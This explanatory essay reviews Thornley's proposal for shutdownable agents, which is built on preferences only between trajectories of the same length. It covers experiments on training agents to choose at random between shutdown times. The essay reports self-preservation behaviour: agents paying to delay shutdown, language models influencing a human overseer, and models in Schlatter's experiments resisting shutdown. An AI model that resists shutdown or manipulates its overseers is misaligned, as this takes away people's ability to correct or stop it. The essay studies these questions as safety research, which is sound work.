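Thornley calls the whole course of events up to shutdown a trajectory. The agent should prefer some trajectories to others of the same length, because otherwise it would do nothing useful. But it should have no preference between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley calls this pattern Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST).

Exact indifference can't make an agent choose at random between shutdown times while still preferring to earn more by any given time. Suppose an agent earns money for its user and can either earn $1 and shut down today, or earn $1 or $2 and shut down tomorrow. If it were indifferent between today's option and each of tomorrow's, it would also have to be indifferent between earning $1 and $2 by tomorrow.

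The agent therefore needs a preferential gap between being shut down today and being shut down tomorrow. It prefers neither, and a small improvement to one doesn't settle the choice. People seem to have such gaps too. Someone torn between two careers may still be torn if one of them pays an extra $100 a year. An agent with gaps has incomplete preferences, so no single utility function describes it. The proposal aims for incomplete preferences because the theorems that predict trouble with off switches assume complete ones.

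Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would choose X every time, and lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose each. By this definition, none of the three agents in the restaurant example prefers the restaurant to home, since each goes out only 76% of the time. This is true even of the noisy agent, which knows that the restaurant is worth 1 more than home.

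### Why the agent wouldn't pay for more time

Thornley argues that an agent that chooses at random between early and late shutdown need not also resist shutdown at random, because in the real world no action settles the shutdown time for certain. Resisting might make early shutdown 1% likely and allowing shutdown might make it 99% likely, but both times remain possible either way. The agent is therefore choosing between two gambles over the same shutdown times, and POST allows it to prefer one gamble to the other.

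Thornley expects that any competent agent that lacks a preference between some outcomes won't give anything up to make one of them more likely. Suppose an ice cream shop spins a wheel to decide the flavour of your free cone, and you have no preference among the flavours. If the server offered to bias the wheel towards one flavour for a dollar, you would keep your dollar.

Now take an agent that has turned out badly and cares only about making paperclips. It can allow shutdown, or it can give up one paperclip to make early shutdown less likely:

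| | Paperclips if shutdown is early | Paperclips if shutdown is late | Chance of late shutdown | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An expected-value maximiser resists shutdown. An agent with no preference between early and late shutdown instead considers each shutdown time separately, and finds that allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip than resisting in each case. Resisting would only change the odds of early and late shutdown, so the agent always allows shutdown. Thornley calls this property neutrality.

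The argument requires resisting shutdown to disadvantage the agent in some way and to bring no benefit at any given shutdown time. Thornley thinks this nearly always holds, since resisting uses up time and computing power, but discusses exceptions. For example, the agent might build its factory on top of the off switch because that was the most convenient site. Having several separate switches would make such an accident unlikely to matter.

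A harder exception arises when survival is evidence of power. Suppose the agent expects to make 10 paperclips if it resists and shutdown comes late, because surviving would show how capable it is. Resisting is now worse if shutdown comes early and better if it comes late, so neutrality doesn't determine whether the agent resists. Thornley replies that surviving after barely resisting would be even stronger evidence of power. The agent would then resist as little as possible, which in one example raises its chance of a late shutdown only from 10% to 10.01%. This makes effective resistance less likely, but it relies on the agent's beliefs following this pattern.

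Plain neutrality also doesn't settle some business decisions. Suppose an agent can take $1 now, or invest and earn $3 later if it is still running. Investing earns nothing if shutdown comes early. Thornley therefore derives a stronger rule, under which the agent adds up the utility it would get at each possible shutdown time and ignores how likely each time is. With one early and one late shutdown time, taking the dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. Adding these utilities requires a common scale for runs of different lengths, much as expected choiceworthiness requires one for different moral theories. Here the developer can choose the scale and train the agent to use it.

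### A reward for variety

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2025, first posted in 2024), Thornley, Roman and colleagues tested whether training can make agents choose at random between shutdown times. Their agents collected coins on small grids. Each grid had a button that postponed shutdown, and pressing it usually gave the agent time to reach a more valuable coin.

An agent went through the same grid many times without remembering earlier runs. For a coin of value c, it received

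reward = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where i is the number of the current run, k is the number of possible shutdown times, and a counts how often the agent has already chosen this run's shutdown time. Dividing by m, the most it could have collected by that time, stops longer runs from paying more. λ is between 0 and 1, so the reward falls when the agent keeps choosing the same time.

Suppose there are two runs and two shutdown times, λ is 0.9, and the agent always collects every coin it can. The first run gives a reward of 1. The second gives 0.95 if the agent repeats its choice and 1.05 if it switches. An agent that always postpones shutdown gets 1.95 in total. An agent that postpones it 76% of the time repeats its choice 64% of the time and averages 1.99. An agent that chooses each time equally often averages 2.00. An agent with no memory of the first run can't deliberately alternate, so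 it does best by choosing evenly at random. Thornley and colleagues prove that even random choice is best for any number of runs above one.

They measured neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice between shutdown times. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva applied the same measure of spread to moral verdicts. With two shutdown times, neutrality is 0 if the agent always chooses the same one and 1 if it chooses each equally often. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the shutdown time it has chosen.

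In the main grid, agents trained with this reward scored 0.99 on neutrality and 0.90 on usefulness, while agents trained only to collect coins scored 0.20 and 0.94. The new reward worked as its designers intended, with little loss of usefulness as they define it, and training took about as many runs with either reward. But each agent learned just one tiny grid, so these results give little idea of what a more capable agent would learn.

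Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 others, none of which was a variant of a training grid. Agents trained to choose randomly scored 0.75 or 0.77 for neutrality, depending on the training algorithm, while ordinarily trained agents scored 0. The randomly choosing agents scored 0.74 for usefulness with both algorithms, compared with 0.67 and 0.64 for ordinarily trained agents. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing randomly kept the agents from memorising the training grids.

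A high neutrality score doesn't show what caused the randomness. An agent that picks one shutdown time in 76% of its choices scores 0.80, whether it has a preferential gap or a firm preference with a lot of random noise in its choices.

### Language models that can pay to stay on

Cullen and colleagues also turned the grids into multiple-choice questions for Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model. After ordinary training, it postponed shutdown for the larger coin in all 1,000 test questions. After training with the new reward, it postponed shutdown in 436 questions and did not in the other 564. In every question, it took the best coin available for the shutdown time it chose.

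They then offered both models a chance to influence a human overseer. In one question, leaving the overseer alone gave 21 coins if shutdown was early and 46 if it was late. Influencing the overseer gave only 8 or 30 coins but made late shutdown much more likely, which raised the expected total from 23.5 to 24.5. A neutral agent would never choose to influence the overseer. The ordinarily trained model did so 91% of the time, and the model trained to choose at random between shutdown times did so 47% of the time. The 47% is hard to interpret because a model that had merely learned to pick at random would produce about the same figure.

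A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* improves on this test with two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers trained the models on questions in which each option led to a definite shutdown time. They then tested the models on 500 questions where a model could make a late shutdown more likely by accepting a lower score at every shutdown time.

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
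|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of paying for a later shutdown | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
| Questions where paying was the likeliest answer | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

These results are better evidence for Thornley's argument. Training that only made the models more random would have moved both averages towards 50%, but Qwen's went past 50% and Llama's moved further away from it. The models had learned something that carried over from guaranteed outcomes to gambles. But they were still far from never giving something up to influence when they were shut down.

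### Improving one option slightly

An experimenter can tell a preferential gap from indifference by making one option slightly better, which philosophers call sweetening, and seeing whether the agent's choices change. An indifferent agent valued the two options equally, so any improvement to one makes it choose that one every time. An agent with a preferential gap still sometimes chooses one option and sometimes the other.

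In the restaurant example, the test adds a bonus to A. The indifferent agent and the agent with a gap both happen to start at 76% in the table. The agent with a gap keeps the same mixture until the bonus reaches 2, when the gap closes.

| Bonus added to A | Noisy, unsure or fluctuating | Indifferent | Preferential gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| 0.1 | 78% | 100% | 76% |
| 1 | 92% | 100% | 76% |
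| 3 | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |

A bonus of 0.1 immediately identifies the indifferent agent but doesn't distinguish the noisy agent from the unsure one, since both move from 76% to 78%. The bonus changes the noisy agent's choice when its error was just large enough to keep it at home, and the unsure agent's choice when its estimate was just below 0.

A small bonus also makes a gap hard to distinguish from noise. An experimenter would need about 6,000 choices with the bonus and 6,000 without it to reliably detect a rise from 76% to 78%. Larger bonuses work better, because noise makes the percentage rise gradually as the bonus grows, while this gap makes it jump suddenly. Under POST, the gap between shutdown times should remain however large the bonus is.

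Thornley and colleagues argue that their grid agents have gaps of this kind. The agents chose a long run with a coin worth 2 over a long run with a coin worth 1, but chose at random between either of these and a short run with a coin worth 1. But the argument combines results from agents trained separately on different grids, and a gap has to belong to a single agent. Cullen and colleagues' language-model results help because they come from a single trained model. It averaged 0.97 on neutrality even though the coin for postponing shutdown was worth between 1 and 25 more than the other in the test questions.

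### Indifference, indecision or experiment

Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, ask more generally when random choice is consistent with a fixed set of preferences. They consider a person who is indifferent between the best options, one who can't compare them, and one who has a favourite but occasionally tries something else.

Suppose someone chooses evenly between x and y, and evenly between x and z, but always chooses y over z. Indecision can explain this pattern, but indifference can't, because someone indifferent between x and each of the others would also be indifferent between y and z. This is a form of the sweetening test, with y as an improved z. POST requires this pattern if x is a short trajectory and y and z are long.

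If an agent chooses randomly because it is experimenting, Ok and Tserenjigmid require that it choose better options more often, so an agent that chooses the restaurant 76% of the time prefers it. The same agent has no preference if it is indecisive. An analyst would therefore draw different conclusions about what is good for the agent from the same choice frequencies.

Ok and Tserenjigmid stress that passing one of their tests doesn't show that the corresponding explanation is correct. In one of their examples, someone picks x over y 99% of the time. This person passes their test for indifference, which depends only on which options the person ever chooses, but they find it more plausible that the person prefers x and occasionally makes a mistake or changes mood. The noisy agent passes all three tests. It chooses every option some of the time, so it could be indifferent among all of them,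 and it chooses better ones more often, so it could be experimenting.

This is a problem for interpreting random choice as a lack of preference. Cullen and colleagues defend that interpretation with the example of a person who picks A over B 70% of the time. They argue that if this person preferred A, the person would be deliberately choosing the worse option 30% of the time, which seems irrational. But someone who prefers A could also choose B by mistake rather than deliberately.

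### A missing preference or a learned habit

Thornley could reply that the word "preference" doesn't matter, because only behaviour affects safety. But the safety argument requires the agent to choose at random between shutdown times when it can do so without giving anything up, and to refuse to give anything up to change the odds of each time. Training rewards the random choice, but the refusal has to be inferred.

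The noisy agent chooses at random but will still sometimes pay to change the odds. Suppose a wheel sends it to the restaurant or home with equal probability, and for 0.1 it can raise the restaurant's chance to 90%. The better odds are worth 0.4 to it, so it has a good reason to pay, and with its usual errors it does so 58% of the time. The unsure agent would also pay if it had not yet read a review. An agent with a preferential gap between the restaurant and home would refuse. Offering to sell better odds can therefore distinguish this agent from the other two, which a small bonus can't do.

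Thornley and colleagues argue that a noisy agent wastes money if it chooses at random when choosing is free and then pays to shift the odds, because it could have shifted them for free by changing how it made the free choices. They prove that the agent would prefer some other available policy, and they expect training to remove such waste from capable agents.

However, training could remove the waste by making the agent either stop paying or stop choosing at random. The noisy agent should stop choosing at random, since it does value the restaurant more. A reward for variety prevents this only in situations the agent recognises as similar to its training. An agent could learn to choose at random in those situations and still pay for more time in others.

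The experiments partly support each reading. In three further tests, Qwen behaved roughly as a neutral agent should. It favoured influencing shutdown when doing so raised its score at every shutdown time, chose about evenly when influence did not affect the score, and leaned against influence that lowered the score. Llama remained reluctant even when influence would have raised its score at every shutdown time. That looks more like a habit of leaving shutdown alone than a lack of preference between shutdown times. Such a habit may be safe, but Thornley's argument gives no reason to expect it to last.

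Llama-3.2-3B's explanations for its choices don't mention a missing preference either. In some sample answers, the reason given for postponing shutdown was that it gave access to the more valuable coin. In another, the reason given for declining was that the button offered no immediate advantage. The model gave each answer before its explanation, so the explanations may just be justifications for a random draw.

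### The price of not caring how long it runs

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) compares a neutral agent to a tax dodger who reasons that it is better not to pay because, whether they go to jail or stay free, they will wish they had kept the money. This reasoning is mistaken because it ignores that paying makes jail less likely.

Thornley anticipates this kind of objection. The reasoning is a mistake for the dodger, who would rather pay and stay free than keep the money and go to jail. A neutral agent has no preference between a short run and a long one, so it isn't making a mistake by its own standard.

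The user may still be worse off. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin before an early shutdown or 100 before a late one. If it chooses between them with equal probability, it averages 50.5 coins but gets the maximum score of 1 on Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness. Thorstad points out that adding coins to the longer run can make this loss as large as we like. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness. Thornley's stronger rule would let a deployed agent make long-term investments, but the agent still wouldn't give up anything to prevent an accidental shutdown.

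Thorstad also doubts that this drawback is necessary. The theorem behind Thornley's proposal applies to an agent that hasn't received a request to shut down. A request would be evidence that stopping is better, as in the off-switch game. Thorstad's dog prefers to eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. An agent that cares about human wishes could similarly stop when asked, without being neutral.

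The shutdown experiments by Schlatter and colleagues give Thorstad some support. Three of the thirteen models resisted shutdown at least 88% of the time. A plain instruction to allow shutdown cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining exactly how to comply. The tasks were harmless, so the results are weak evidence about a capable agent with a strong reason to resist.

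Thornley and colleagues reply that treating requests as evidence works only if the agent already aims at what humans want. They intend neutrality as a second line of defence for when it doesn't. Thorstad thinks an agent's values would have to be much worse than imperfect for it to ignore an emphatic warning of catastrophe. But Carey's example shows that a small flaw can be enough, since a sign error in the system's beliefs left it with no reason to obey the human even though it regarded the human as informative.

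### Neutral agents and unsure agents

The two approaches to safety fail in different circumstances. An agent that is unsure of its values has less reason to defer as it learns, and no reason if the human makes too many mistakes. Neither limit applies to a neutral agent. Even if it is certain of its values and they are as bad as the paperclip maker's, the argument that it won't spend resources to delay shutdown still applies.

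But neutrality gives people much less than value uncertainty does. An agent that wants what humans want, but is unsure what that is, has a reason to ask questions and change its plans in response to the answers. A neutral agent with bad values has no such reason, and pursues those values until someone shuts it down. The gaps in its preferences also have a different source from those that Benavoli and colleagues recommend allowing for. In their model, the human can't compare some options, and the robot defers because it is trying to serve that human.

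The two dispositions can conflict. When an action might be harmful, an unsure agent would give something up to let an informed human switch it off. A neutral agent wouldn't give up anything to make shutdown more or less likely. If its off switch broke and was expensive to repair, it would have no reason of its own to repair it.
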